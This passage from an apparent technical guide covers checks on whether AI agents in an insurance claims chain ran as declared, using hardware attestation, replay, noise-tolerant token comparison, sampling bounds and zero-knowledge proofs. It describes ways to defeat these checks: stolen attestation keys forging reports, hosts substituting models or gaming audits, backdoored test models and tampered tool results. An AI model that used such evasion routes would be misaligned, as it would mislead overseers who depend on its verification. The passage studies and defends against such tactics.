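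The problem becomes harder when an agent delegates work that the insurer cannot see. Suppose v2 asks a supplier's agent to price the worktop, checks that agent's evidence, and includes the price in its estimate. The insurer's check of v2 and v2's check of the supplier are not enough for the insurer to trust the supplier, because v2 may accept firmware that the insurer would refuse, or its check may be a week old and out of date.

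Forough and colleagues explain that current attestation mainly works between two parties. Whether trust can pass along a chain depends on what each claim covers, how the agents delegate work, and whether an agent in the middle has authority to vouch for the next one. They find no complete method that handles execution, origin, freshness, revocation and the scope of delegation together.

The insurer has two partial solutions. It can demand the supplier's evidence and appraise it directly, but it then needs approved measurements for software it has never dealt with. Or it can rely on v2's verdict, provided that v2's own measurement covers the rules it applied to the supplier. The second option is less work, but a mistake in v2's rules would affect every claim.

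Even a full set of matching reports would not show that the agents preserved the officer's instructions. If the officer asks for local prices and v1 leaves that out of its description, every later agent can run exactly as declared while working from an incomplete request. Forough and colleagues note that no standard mechanism proves that a final action stayed within what the user authorised.

Omega avoids part of the composition problem by putting all the agents of an application in one confidential virtual machine. The agents share a single hardware root, and the report for each result combines the measurements of the agents, models and policies involved. Bodea and colleagues used the Tamarin prover, a program that analyses security protocols, to prove that a user who accepts the report has a result from a genuine Omega system in the required configuration. The proof assumes the hardware's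 attestation works correctly.

In the claims chain, this design would require v2's provider to load its model into the same machine as the insurer's agents. Encrypted memory might make that acceptable, but the agents would then depend on Omega's internal barriers to keep them apart. The prototype does not yet include the hardware-enforced barriers between privilege levels, and the researchers tested its performance without those barriers or the measured start-up described in step 1.

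For agents that stay with separate companies, Forough and colleagues describe BlockA2A, which combines attestation at each agent with a blockchain-based log of what the agents did. The insurer's case is simpler. It can rerun v1, v3 and v4, so it needs an attestation only for v2 and has to match just two hashes, the description that left v1 and the estimate that reached v3. (Attesting v3 instead would not help, because that leaves v2's run unconfirmed.)

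### Choosing the hardware

TEE platforms differ mainly in how much they isolate and whether they protect the GPU. The table draws on the comparison by Forough and colleagues.

| Platform | What it isolates | GPU memory | Likely use in an agent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | Part of one program | Not covered | Keys, or a small checking program |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | Covered only with a confidential GPU | A whole agent |
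| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | Covered only with a confidential GPU | A whole agent |
| Arm TrustZone | A separate secure area of the chip | Not covered | Small models on phones and other devices |
| Arm CCA | A virtual machine, called a realm | Covered only with a confidential GPU | Newer Arm servers and devices, so far mostly in research |
| NVIDIA H100 in confidential mode | GPU memory and execution | Covered | Large models, together with a protected processor |

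A large model such as v2's needs a confidential GPU together with TDX or SEV-SNP. If the provider protects only the CPU, the model's weights and calculations leave the TEE when they move to the GPU. The insurer would then have evidence only about the program that called the model, not about the model's calculations.

### What attestation costs

Forough and colleagues take their H100 figure from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which measured a 4–8% loss in throughput. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An insurer that sends short descriptions to v2 one at a time should therefore expect a larger loss than one that sends them in batches.

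Protection can also limit how many requests a server handles at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) compared two models on an H100, with and without protection, and found a relatively stable gap in throughput. With protection on, the larger model could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured losses on the newer B200 from under 1% to almost 40%, depending on the software.

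| Study | GPUs | Model or software | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | Loss shrinks with larger batches and inputs | 4–8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Serving software as shipped | About 35–39% |
| The same | One B200 | Software adapted to confidential mode | Under 1% |
| The same | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | About 1.5% |
| The same | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted software | About 3% |

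Asad and Grunseid trace the high figures to the way software sends work to the GPU. Each instruction crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a synthetic test, producing one token took 181 separate instructions, and confidential mode raised the time from 2,644 to 6,358 microseconds. When the software recorded the whole step and sent it as one unit, the time rose only from 2,500 to 2,589 microseconds. Using several GPUs adds a further delay, because the chips also have to encrypt what they send one another.

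The two researchers work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they changed only the protection settings between paired runs on the same machine. Their explanation also suggests why the loss on one type of GPU can vary so widely. A provider that quotes a loss of 3% should state which serving software it uses.

Throughput does not include the time needed to produce and check the evidence, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. In Omega, attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. Attesting each input and output added about 0.2 seconds. At those speeds, if v2's host can reuse the first three results, 1,000 claims would need about 226 seconds of attestation, or 0.23 seconds each. If the host repeated every step for every claim, attestation would take almost 26 seconds per claim. Reuse is safe only while the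 machine keeps running and nobody can alter the model in its protected memory.

### The host has to take part

The insurer cannot attest v2 from outside. The provider has to run the model on suitable hardware, have the software measure the weights, return evidence with each answer, and let someone inspect the software that produces the report. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (*VET Your Agent*, 2025) observe that many deployed agents call models through another company's interface and treat that service as a trusted component.

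They describe two ways to get evidence about such a service without its help. The insurer could run a small program in its own TEE that sends the description to v2's host and records the reply. Or it could use a Web Proof, in which a notary helps certify the transcript of an encrypted connection. Their Web Proofs typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary call. Either method can show an outsider that the host returned $8,200 and that the insurer did not invent the figure, but not which model the host used, so v2 remains unverified.

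An insurer looking for a provider in 2026 should distinguish confidential servers from attested answers. Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 technology leaders, in which 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were testing it. Those figures cover many kinds of work and do not show how many model providers let a customer check an individual answer. The commercial service that Forough and colleagues identify is Microsoft's Azure, whose confidential virtual machines hosted TEEChat, a research chat system. They name no commercial model provider that returns evidence with each answer, and conclude that no established framework yet protects agents end to end.

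If v2's provider refuses, the insurer could rent confidential servers and run an open-weight model on them. It could then measure the weights itself and would no longer depend on the provider's software. This does not help if a contract requires the provider's own model.

### Stolen attestation keys

Attestation depends on the chip's key staying secret. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail, which SecurityWeek reports requires physical access to the server. According to The Hacker News (2025), the researchers extracted attestation keys from "fully updated machines in trusted status" with Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. They also showed that an attacker could use stolen keys to compromise NVIDIA's GPU protection and run AI workloads outside any trusted execution environment (TEE).

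*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes how the researchers then forged an Intel report with meaningless measurements, which passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. For v2, a forged report could name the approved model while a different one produced the estimate. The signature would be valid, and a correct nonce would not expose the forgery, because whoever holds the key can sign a new nonce.

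According to the same post, Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not defend against physical attacks of this kind. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue mitigations. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from Omega's guarantees, so their proof does not cover a stolen key.

Forough and colleagues describe a February 2026 attack that broke secrecy but did not forge evidence. It exploited the fact that some systems save time by keeping only part of a model inside the TEE, and it recovered hidden weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes. Partial protection is also a poor choice for v2, because the evidence does not cover calculations outside the TEE unless the software inside checks their results.

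The risk TEE.fail poses to the insurer depends on who might attack v2. Attestation remains a strong defence against an intruder who takes over the host's software through the network, because the intruder has no physical access to the servers. A dishonest host, however, can open its own servers to steal an attestation key. A single false estimate may not justify the effort, since the policy pays at most $10,000, but one stolen key could support false evidence for every claim until somebody revoked it.

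The attacker also need not own the server that runs v2. If the insurer's verifier accepts any genuine chip of the right type, a key from a machine elsewhere is enough to forge evidence. The insurer can reduce this risk by accepting evidence only from listed chips in a known data centre. This protects the insurer more if v2's provider rents those machines from a separate cloud company that controls the building, because the provider would then need help from someone with access to the machines to forge evidence from a listed chip.

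## Running the step twice

Attestation depends on v2's host installing suitable hardware and on the chip's key staying secret. If either is in doubt, the insurer can use dual execution. Its usual form is replay, in which a verifier reruns the declared model on the recorded input, usually after the original run. Comparing the two outputs would show whether v2 ran as declared if the model always returned the same text. But the model may return a different figure on a second request, which is why v2 became the break in the chain, so the outputs can differ even when v2 ran as declared.

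### Replaying v2 from the record

Zhou gives a short procedure for replay. The steps below follow it and add the results of tool calls, which it leaves out.

1. Get v1's description from v1 and check it against the hash that v1 signed. Without that record, replay cannot start.
2. Collect the result of every tool call v2 made, such as the cabinet prices it looked up.
3. Load the declared model version with the recorded seed and settings.
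4. Run the model on the description. When it asks for a tool, supply the recorded result instead of calling the tool again.
5. Compare the new output with the estimate in the ledger.
6. Give a verdict. Level *full* requires an exact match, and level *statistical* a set degree of agreement. For an agent at level *none*, the verdict is "inconclusive".

Currently, v2 gets no verdict because its level is *none*. To get one, the insurer has to either persuade the host to run the model more reproducibly or find a comparison that does not need identical text.

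The recorded tool results matter because prices change. An honest rerun in June using June's prices would not match an estimate from March. But if v2 wrote the record itself, an attacker could invent a price and the replay would confirm the false estimate. The price service should therefore sign its replies. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial platform built for replay, where a request can include a hash of the outside documents and tool outputs it relies on. The paper lists signed logs of external calls as future work.

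Each EigenAI request also fixes the software container, the type of GPU, the driver version, the rules for choosing words and the seed. Zhou's ledger record holds the seed but none of the others. The extra fields are necessary, since outputs in tests by Alves and colleagues always matched between two machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs but never between an H100 and the older A100.

### Why one model gives two answers

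Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A language model performs a huge number of additions to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. To use its GPUs efficiently, a server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The estimate for a kitchen can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

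The rounding usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from that token. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on SGLang, a popular program for serving models, and got a different answer to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, produced 80 different outputs.

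### How much one text comparison is worth

Zhou compares texts character by character:

CharMatch = (positions at which both texts have the same character) ÷ (length of the longer text)

This measure penalizes small differences harshly. If the second run adds "About" at the start and is otherwise identical, every later character shifts and the score drops to almost zero.

Across the nine models in Zhou's ranking, two runs of the same model agreed at 53.8% of positions on average, compared with 11.4% for two different models. Zhou describes running 100 prompts ten times each, which would take 9,000 calls for nine models, but reports 5,400, so some part of the study was smaller than described.

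The averages also hide a split on programming tasks, where a pair of outputs scored either above 0.95 or below 0.5, depending on whether the second run diverged from the first. No single threshold handles both cases well. For prose, Zhou suggests a threshold of 0.10, which is below the average score for two different models, so a typical substitute model could pass. In Zhou's pipeline test, the threshold was 0.85 and the analysis agent's certificate named Claude Sonnet 4, which averaged only 0.823 against itself, so some honest runs would presumably fail.

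How often would an honest run fail? Zhou doesn't say, but the published figures allow an estimate. Let h be the share of honest runs that fail one comparison, and s the share of substituted models that pass. Zhou chose thresholds using Youden's J, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

J = 1 − h − s

At a threshold of 0.146 for all nine models together, J was 0.572, so h + s = 0.428. Elsewhere, Zhou puts s at 2% or less for a threshold of 0.15. If both figures hold, h is at least 0.408, so about 41% of honest runs fail a single comparison.

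Another of Zhou's figures casts doubt on this. The test's F1 score, which combines the share of cases it finds with the share of its findings that are right, was 0.873. If that score is for detecting pairs from the same model, at least 77% of honest runs must pass and at most 23% fail, but at least 20% of substitutes also pass. If it is for detecting pairs from different models, the 41% and the 2% can both be right. Zhou does not specify which. Either way, the two error rates add up to about 43 percentage points, which is far too high for an insurer to accuse a host of fraud over one mismatch.

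Combining several comparisons works better than relying on one. Suppose the 41% and 2% figures are right and the comparisons are independent. If the insurer required ten passes in a row, it would reject an honest host more than 99% of the time. If it required at least three passes in ten, it would reject an honest host about 1.4% of the time and accept a substitute about 0.1% of the time. However, this result applies to the ten claims as a group, so the insurer cannot use it to determine whether the $8,200 is genuine.

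Zhou's substitution tests also used several prompts at a time. Zhou trained hidden backdoors into three small open models and compared each altered model with the original. With ten prompts, replay detected 99.1% of the substitutions on average and at least 90% in each of 357 configurations. The altered models were easy to detect because their outputs matched the originals' at only 5.7% of positions. Zhou does not report a false-alarm rate for the unaltered models or establish whether a more careful attacker could keep the outputs closer to the original's.

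### Making the model repeat itself

If a server always did its additions in the same order, replay would need no threshold. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published GPU routines that do this at any batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), they gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of one model with an overhead of about 61.5%, which SGLang's developers later reduced to about 34%. *LLM-42* (January 2026) found a worse case, in which one request that needed determinism forced its whole batch onto the slower routines and cut throughput by 56%. The paper suggested that such slowdowns might explain why people used deterministic inference mainly for debugging and verification.

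The overhead has since fallen. *CoRun* (2026) uses padding and scheduling to give a request the same result without the special routines, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the size and shape of the batch and runs the standard routines. Xin and colleagues keep the fast routines but fix the settings that a server would otherwise adjust to its load. In November 2026 they reported 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token on two models, one with 70 billion parameters. The deterministic modes built into SGLang and vLLM, another popular serving program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. With Xin and colleagues' method, outputs repeat only while the fixed settings stay the same, so a replay record has to include those settings.

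An inference mode labeled "deterministic" may still produce different results when a step is run twice. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, call inference deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state for the random choices agree, bit for bit, at every output position that both runs reach. They compared logits, the raw scores from which a model picks each token, in two deterministic configurations of vLLM and two of SGLang. Three of the four configurations matched throughout with Llama3.1-8B, but all four produced mismatches in every category of test with Gemma3-4B. A small difference in scores need not change the text, but an insurer should test the exact model and server it will depend on. Qin and colleagues' own engine, which comes with computer-checked proofs, passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

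| System | Reported cost | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' routines | About 61.5% overhead, later 34% in SGLang | Figures for one early implementation |
| EigenAI | 1.8% more latency | One type of GPU at a time |
| Xin and colleagues | 1.04–1.17 times normal time per token | Fixed settings must stay the same |
| Qin and colleagues | Slower than SGLang's deterministic mode, faster than vLLM's in writing long answers | Proofs assume that some components, such as the compiler, work correctly |

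The baselines differ, so the overheads are only roughly comparable, but by late 2026 exact replay is practical for a company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers. It is harder for the insurer with v2, because its host has to switch on such a mode, record the settings and keep the same type of GPU available. The insurer does not have to trust the host to do this, because a host that doesn't will fail the replay.

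Someone other than the host must also be able to run the model. If the weights are secret, only the developer can replay v2. This helps when v2's host is a reseller separate from the developer, but not when the developer is dishonest, because it would be checking its own work. Determinism alone doesn't show that a server ran the right model, since it can also run the wrong one deterministically.

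### Comparing tokens with a tolerance for noise

When the second machine has a different GPU or serving program, exact matching fails again. Karvonen and colleagues' method, Token-DiFR, tolerates these differences, but it needs the model's weights and a seed that the host and verifier share.

The verifier does not write a new answer. It feeds the prompt and the host's finished answer into the model in a single pass, which gives the scores of all possible tokens at each position. It then adds the random noise that the seed determines. The highest total marks the token the verifier would have chosen, and the verifier records

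gap = (total for the verifier's token) − (total for the host's token)

The gap is zero if the two tokens are the same, and small if they differ only because rounding changed a close choice. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range it has measured on honest servers.

This method works because it follows the host's text. In the researchers' tests, more than 98% of tokens matched, and one mismatch did not affect the comparison of later tokens, as it would in a full rerun. If each token had a 98% chance of matching, only about 13% of 100-token answers would match from beginning to end (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13).

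The method distinguished a model from a heavily compressed copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because the altered model still chose the same token more than 95% of the time. A repair estimate may be only a hundred tokens long, so the insurer would have to pool several estimates, and the verdict would again apply to the group. With one of the three models, the difference between GPU types was large enough to hide the smallest changes. The researchers have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a server in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one.

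An average over thousands of tokens also detects some attacks better than others. If the host runs the right model and then changes $8,200 to $9,900, only a few tokens differ and the average barely moves. The insurer should therefore check the gaps for the digits of the amount separately. A large gap there is suspicious even if the rest of the text matches perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues did not test this attack, but they suggest scores that give more weight to rare, large gaps.

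They also present a more sensitive method, in which the host sends a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its answer. This can detect a heavily compressed model within two tokens, but it does not show that the model wrote the text. A host could invent an estimate, run the right model over the invented text and send the matching fingerprint. For v2, this method protects well against a host that saves money by using a cheaper model, but poorly against one that forges figures.

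### Comparing the estimate instead of its wording

The insurer pays a sum of money, so it may not matter if one run calls the cabinets "ruined" and the other "damaged beyond repair". The insurer can require v2 to return the amount and the list of repairs as separate fields, and then compare only those fields.

Ordinary code should read the fields and compare their values, because two estimates could match in nearly every character and still differ by $5,000. In Zhou's study, scores for the same model were 12.2 times those for different models on maths problems, but only 2.6 times on JSON, probably because structured answers share field names and punctuation whichever model writes them.

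*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) applies this approach to a system in which code makes the final decision. A model can only propose an action, as a record with an action type, a target, parameters and a reason, and fixed rules approve or reject it. A separate script reconstructed all 7,500 executed actions from the logged proposals and context. The script reapplied the rules without rerunning the model, so the result does not show why the model proposed anything. Similarly, if an insurer has v2 list the repairs and code multiply them by prices from a table, replay can confirm the arithmetic exactly and leave only the list uncertain.

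For the part of the step that depends on the model, the insurer needs a tolerance, which it should set by measuring how much the model's estimates vary. It might run the declared model 20 times on v1's description and get estimates between $7,600 and $8,900. The $8,200 estimate would pass, but an attacker who understands the test could submit $8,900 and also pass, costing the insurer $1,300 more than the model's lowest estimate. The comparison limits the overpayment but does not establish that v2's model ran, because another model, or a person with a price list, could produce an estimate in the same range.

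### What fifty passed checks establish

Replaying every estimate may be too slow or expensive, so the insurer might check a sample. Zhou derives a limit on what could remain undetected. Let p be the share of all steps on which a substituted model would fail the comparison. If the insurer draws n steps at random, the chance that all of them pass is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose all n do pass. The insurer can then rule out any p that would have made this outcome very unlikely, say less likely than α. The largest p it cannot rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = α. Calling that value ε,

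ε = 1 − α^(1/n)

and Zhou's theorem states that the true share is at most ε, with confidence 1 − α. For n = 50 and α = 0.01, this gives 1 − 0.01^0.02 = 0.088. (Zhou prints 0.089.) After 50 passes out of 50, up to 88 of every 1,000 steps could still diverge.

| Checks, all passed | Steps that could still diverge, per 1,000 (99% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 369 |
| 50 | 88 |
| 100 | 45 |
| 200 | 23 |
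| 500 | 9 |

To get below 1 in 1,000, the insurer would need about 4,600 checks without a single failure.

The bound describes the host's average behaviour. It does not show that any particular estimate is correct, because an attacker can behave honestly on almost every claim and cheat on a chosen few. If v2 inflates one estimate in 1,000 and the insurer checks 50 of them at random, the insurer will miss the false one 95% of the time. To confirm a particular estimate, the insurer has to replay it. It would be sensible for the insurer to replay the estimate for every large claim and a random sample of the rest.

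The formula assumes that the checks are a random sample of real work and that the host cannot recognise them. Both assumptions are easy to break. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a host could run the right model only for the kind of request that auditors can easily check. The insurer can avoid this by choosing which claims to replay after v2 has answered them. The host must also keep the same model after the audit, because the bound covers only the model that produced the sampled answers.

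The formula also requires every check to pass. At a failure rate of 41%, an honest host would almost never pass 50 checks in a row, so the bound is practical only when honest reruns nearly always match. Deterministic servers meet that requirement, but most of the hosted models in Zhou's study do not.

### A second operator, or a second model

Whoever runs the step again must be outside v2's control. Different company names are weak evidence of this, because two resellers may buy from the same supplier and two hosts may rent machines in the same building. A second host could also save money by copying the first host's answer. The insurer should send v1's description to each host directly and show neither host the other's answer. It still cannot rule out that the hosts talk privately.

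Which model to use for the second run depends on what the insurer wants to know. Running the same model again can confirm that v2 did what it declared, but it will repeat any mistake the model makes about kitchen prices. A different model may catch that mistake, but agreement between the two runs would not show which model ran at v2.

Agreement between the two models is stronger evidence for the figure if they tend to make different mistakes. Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, a method from the 1970s in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote decides the output. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their faults were independent.

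Language models share errors as well. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Suppose v2 and a second model are each wrong on 5% of estimates. If their errors were independent, they would agree on a wrong figure for at most 0.25% of estimates. If the second model repeats 40% of v2's errors, they agree on a wrong figure for 2%, at least eight times as many.

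In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave agents questions about small tables and secretly altered what a tool returned. In one case, the tool returned the right revenue figure but listed it under the wrong shop. With one altered result per task, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 89% of 118 questions correctly. When the researchers reran the whole task and used the second answer, the model got all of them right. However, even a careful second run can fail if it shares data with the first.

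This "double pass" worked without comparing the two answers, because the alteration happened only once and the second run could obtain clean data. In a separate experiment with 24 tasks, second attempts succeeded in 48 of 48 cases with clean data and in 0 of 48 when the tool altered all the relevant values again. If v2 and a second host both read the same corrupted price table, both will produce the same wrong estimate and the comparison will pass. An independent run needs its own source of prices as well as its own server.

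Tao and Yin also tried showing the first answer to the second run and asking it to check. By automatic scoring, this version got 90% correct, little better than a single run. People who rescored 20 of the tasks found no difference between this version and the blind second run, so it is unclear whether seeing the first answer does harm. Keeping the second run blind is still safer, since it is no harder to arrange and leaves two separate answers to compare.

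### When the two runs disagree

With exact replay, a mismatch shows that something in the record is wrong, and any third party with the same setup can repeat the test. Alves and colleagues build their dispute process on this. Operators deposit a stake. If someone challenges a result, a committee reruns it inside trusted hardware, and each member votes on whether the bytes match. The result stands if at least two thirds vote that they do. Otherwise the operator loses its stake and the committee's majority output replaces the disputed one.

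One honest rerun is enough to expose a false result, but the vote requires the holders of two-thirds of the stake to be honest. An operator can lose its deposit if slightly more than a third of the committee votes against a correct result. The insurer would also rely again on the hardware that protects each committee member's run, which stolen keys can compromise.

The deposit is there to make cheating unprofitable. If a false result earns G, the penalty is S and the chance of a successful challenge is π, the expected gain is

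(1 − π)G − πS

This is negative when π is greater than G/(G + S). For a payment at the policy limit of $10,000 and a deposit of $90,000, the insurer would have to challenge more than one claim in ten. The calculation applies to a host that wants to keep its money, but not to an intruder who has taken over the host's server and has no deposit to lose.

When outputs vary naturally, a mismatch between two runs does not show which one is wrong, or even that either is. The insurer can ask a third host and take the middle figure. If two of the three hosts are honest, the third cannot push the result outside the range between their estimates. For example, if the honest estimates are $8,000 and $8,400 and the third host reports $10,000, the result is $8,400. However, the verified chain now starts from the insurer's decision to trust the group, much as it starts from a loss adjuster after a human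 review.

If the three figures are far apart, the estimate should go to an adjuster, because averaging them would hide the disagreement. The mark on v2 should stay until the adjuster decides. The same applies when the second host fails to answer, because treating no answer as agreement would let an attacker pass the check by blocking that host's reply.

### Keeping the second run from paying

Running v2 again is harmless if it only calculates a figure, but running v4 again could send the money a second time, as restored agents did in every trial of the earlier test with a simulated bank. A run used as a check must therefore be unable to act.

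He and Yu's separation of proposals from actions provides this. Both runs of v4 propose a payment order, and neither holds the payment credential. Ordinary code compares the payee, amount and claim number in the two proposals. If they match, the code sends one order, with a reference number it derives from the claim so that the bank can recognise a repeat. In He and Yu's design, only the trusted software holds credentials for changing anything, and the system refuses an action when a check cannot finish.

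If v2 reserves a contractor or saves a note to memory while it prices the kitchen, a second run would repeat these smaller effects too. Supplying recorded results prevents this in a replay. A parallel run has no recording yet, so the second host should get only tools that read data.

### The cost of running everything again

Zhou also gives a limit on efficiency. If a step takes W units of computation and k verifiers each repeat it in full, the useful share of the total is

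W ÷ (W + kW) = 1/(k + 1)

Rerunning every step once leaves at most half of the computation for useful work, and rerunning every step three times leaves a quarter. Zhou argues that no method that uses less computation works for every possible model.

The limit applies only to full re-execution. Karvonen and colleagues' verifier reads a finished answer in one pass, and they note that reading often has three to five times the throughput of writing. If the check takes a third to a fifth as much computation as the original run, 75% to 83% of the total computation remains useful. Sampling reduces the overhead further. If an insurer fully reruns 5% of its claims once, about 95% of its computation remains useful.

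These shares matter a great deal to a company that serves millions of requests an hour, but less to the insurer. Repeating a 1,000-token estimate costs less than about a cent at the few dollars per million tokens that Karvonen and colleagues cite, against a payment of $7,700. The delay is more noticeable. Tao and Yin's double pass took 35.9 seconds on average, compared with 16.9 for a single run, though two hosts working at the same time would avoid most of that delay.

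## Proving the computation or checking the result

The insurer cannot rerun v2 if the provider keeps the model's weights secret. The provider can instead use the weights to produce a cryptographic proof that the declared model wrote the estimate, and the insurer can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. Alternatively, the insurer can ignore what ran at v2 and check whether the estimate meets a written specification.

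### Why a proof can be quicker to check than the computation

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) writes the statement to prove as y = F(W, x, r), where y is the output, W the weights, x the prompt and r a random seed that the server did not choose. For v2, the statement is that the estimate e equals M₂(x), which the chain theorem leaves open.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment reveals nothing about the data, and nobody can later open it to different data. A proof must be *complete*, meaning an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement, and *sound*, meaning a dishonest prover cannot convince the verifier of a false one. A proof is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns only that the statement is true, and *succinct* if it is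 short and quick to check.

Solberg's system uses sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single value. Running a model consists largely of computing such sums. For example, let g(a, b) = 1 + 3a + 2ab, and suppose the host claims that the values of g add up to 12 over the four cases where a and b are each 0 or 1.

1. The host adds up the two cases for b and sends the result as a formula in a, which is 2 + 8a. The insurer checks that its values at a = 0 and a = 1, which are 2 and 10, add up to 12.
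2. The insurer picks a random value for a, say 5. The formula gives 42, so the host must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 42.
3. The host sends g(5, b) = 16 + 10b. Its values at 0 and 1 are 16 and 26, which add up to 42.
4. The insurer picks a random b, say 3. The formula gives 46, and the insurer calculates g(5, 3) and also gets 46.

If the host claims 13, it has to send a wrong formula in step 1. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the wrong formula and the correct one almost certainly give different values at a random a. The host then has another false claim to defend, and the insurer finds the error at the end through its own calculation. Each variable adds one round, so a sum of about a million terms takes only 20 rounds. In a real proof, a hash function supplies the random numbers so the host can work alone, and the final value comes from opening the commitment.

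These systems calculate modulo a prime, so two numbers count as equal if they differ by a multiple of it. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, and some of a model's intermediate sums reach a similar size. A host could change such a sum by the prime and still pass the check, so Solberg's proof also has to keep every value within safe bounds.

### A chain of proofs that stops at a failure

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use proofs to link the steps of an agent's work. They run the agent's code in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which executes an ordinary program and proves that this program turned a given input into a given output. The virtual machine can also run the program that checks proofs, which makes the proofs recursive. The proof of step k, written πₖ, covers three facts:

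- The previous proof, πₖ₋₁, is valid.
- Step k started from the state in which step k − 1 ended.
- The committed program turned that state into the new one.

By induction, a valid final proof shows that every step was valid and ran in this order. If step 2 fails, the check inside step 3 also fails, so nobody can produce a valid proof for step 3 or any later step. Lin and colleagues call this fail-stop security.

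Zhou's ledger marks a break and lets later agents continue with lower trust. With recursive proofs, by contrast, v3 could not produce a proof unless v2 had supplied one. Without v2's proof, v4 could not prove its payment order, but it could still send it. The insurer therefore still needs code that withholds the payment credential until a valid proof arrives.

Stopping is sensible before a payment, but it lets an attacker at v2 block every claim by withholding proofs. A loss adjuster who approved the estimate could restart the chain only if v3's program accepts the adjuster's signature in place of v2's proof. The insurer would have to write that option into the program before committing to the program.

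Lin and colleagues measured a five-step prototype on a laptop:

| Step | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the operator's face | 15.0 s | 238 KB | 14 ms |
| Check the agent's configuration | 31.4 s | 488 KB | 28 ms |
| First turn of the task | 40.1 s | 737 KB | 43 ms |
| Second turn | 37.7 s | 987 KB | 74 ms |
| Third turn | 38.3 s | 1,236 KB | 93 ms |

According to their appendix, the final proof is 150–250 KB however long the chain is, but the measured proofs grow by about 250 KB per step. At that rate, a 40-step chain would end with a proof of about 10 MB, which is still manageable.

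More seriously, these proofs do not cover the language model. The agent calls a model on a remote server and proves only that the reply came from that server, so its proof, like a Web Proof, would leave v2 unverified. Zhou says the system proves a model's entire calculation, and that this takes about 120 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters. Lin and colleagues report no such measurement, so the 120 seconds is at best a rough estimate.

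The prototype also links the steps of one agent, but in the claims chain, several companies would have to produce proofs that fit together. Balan and colleagues call this kind of linking a research gap for AI pipelines, and in March 2025 they knew of no complete pipeline with end-to-end proofs.

### What it costs to prove a model's run

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) report that existing proof systems take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. By November 2026, Solberg could prove a run of Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, over 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. The proof is 134.8 MiB, and one processor core can check it in 19 seconds. Across the models tested, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model.

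Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with about 400 billion parameters. Its proofs are about 18.8 MB and hide the weights. On one GPU, it processes about 111 tokens per second in batches. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single token that follows a given text. An amount like $8,200 usually takes several tokens, so the insurer would need FlashProve's optional check of the whole reply, which uses a looser criterion.

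Smaller proofs exist, but so far only for smaller models. *NanoZK* (2026) keeps the proof for each part of a layer to about 3.6 KB, but its measurements of complete layers stop at a width of 128, far below that of a commercial model. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a June survey, describes such systems as early-stage infrastructure. That description still seems fair for proofs, though their cost alone would no longer deter an insurer. Solberg estimates that proving a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. At that size, proving 10,000 claims a year would cost $640, and the proofs would take about 53 hours to check on one core and fill 1.3 TiB of storage.

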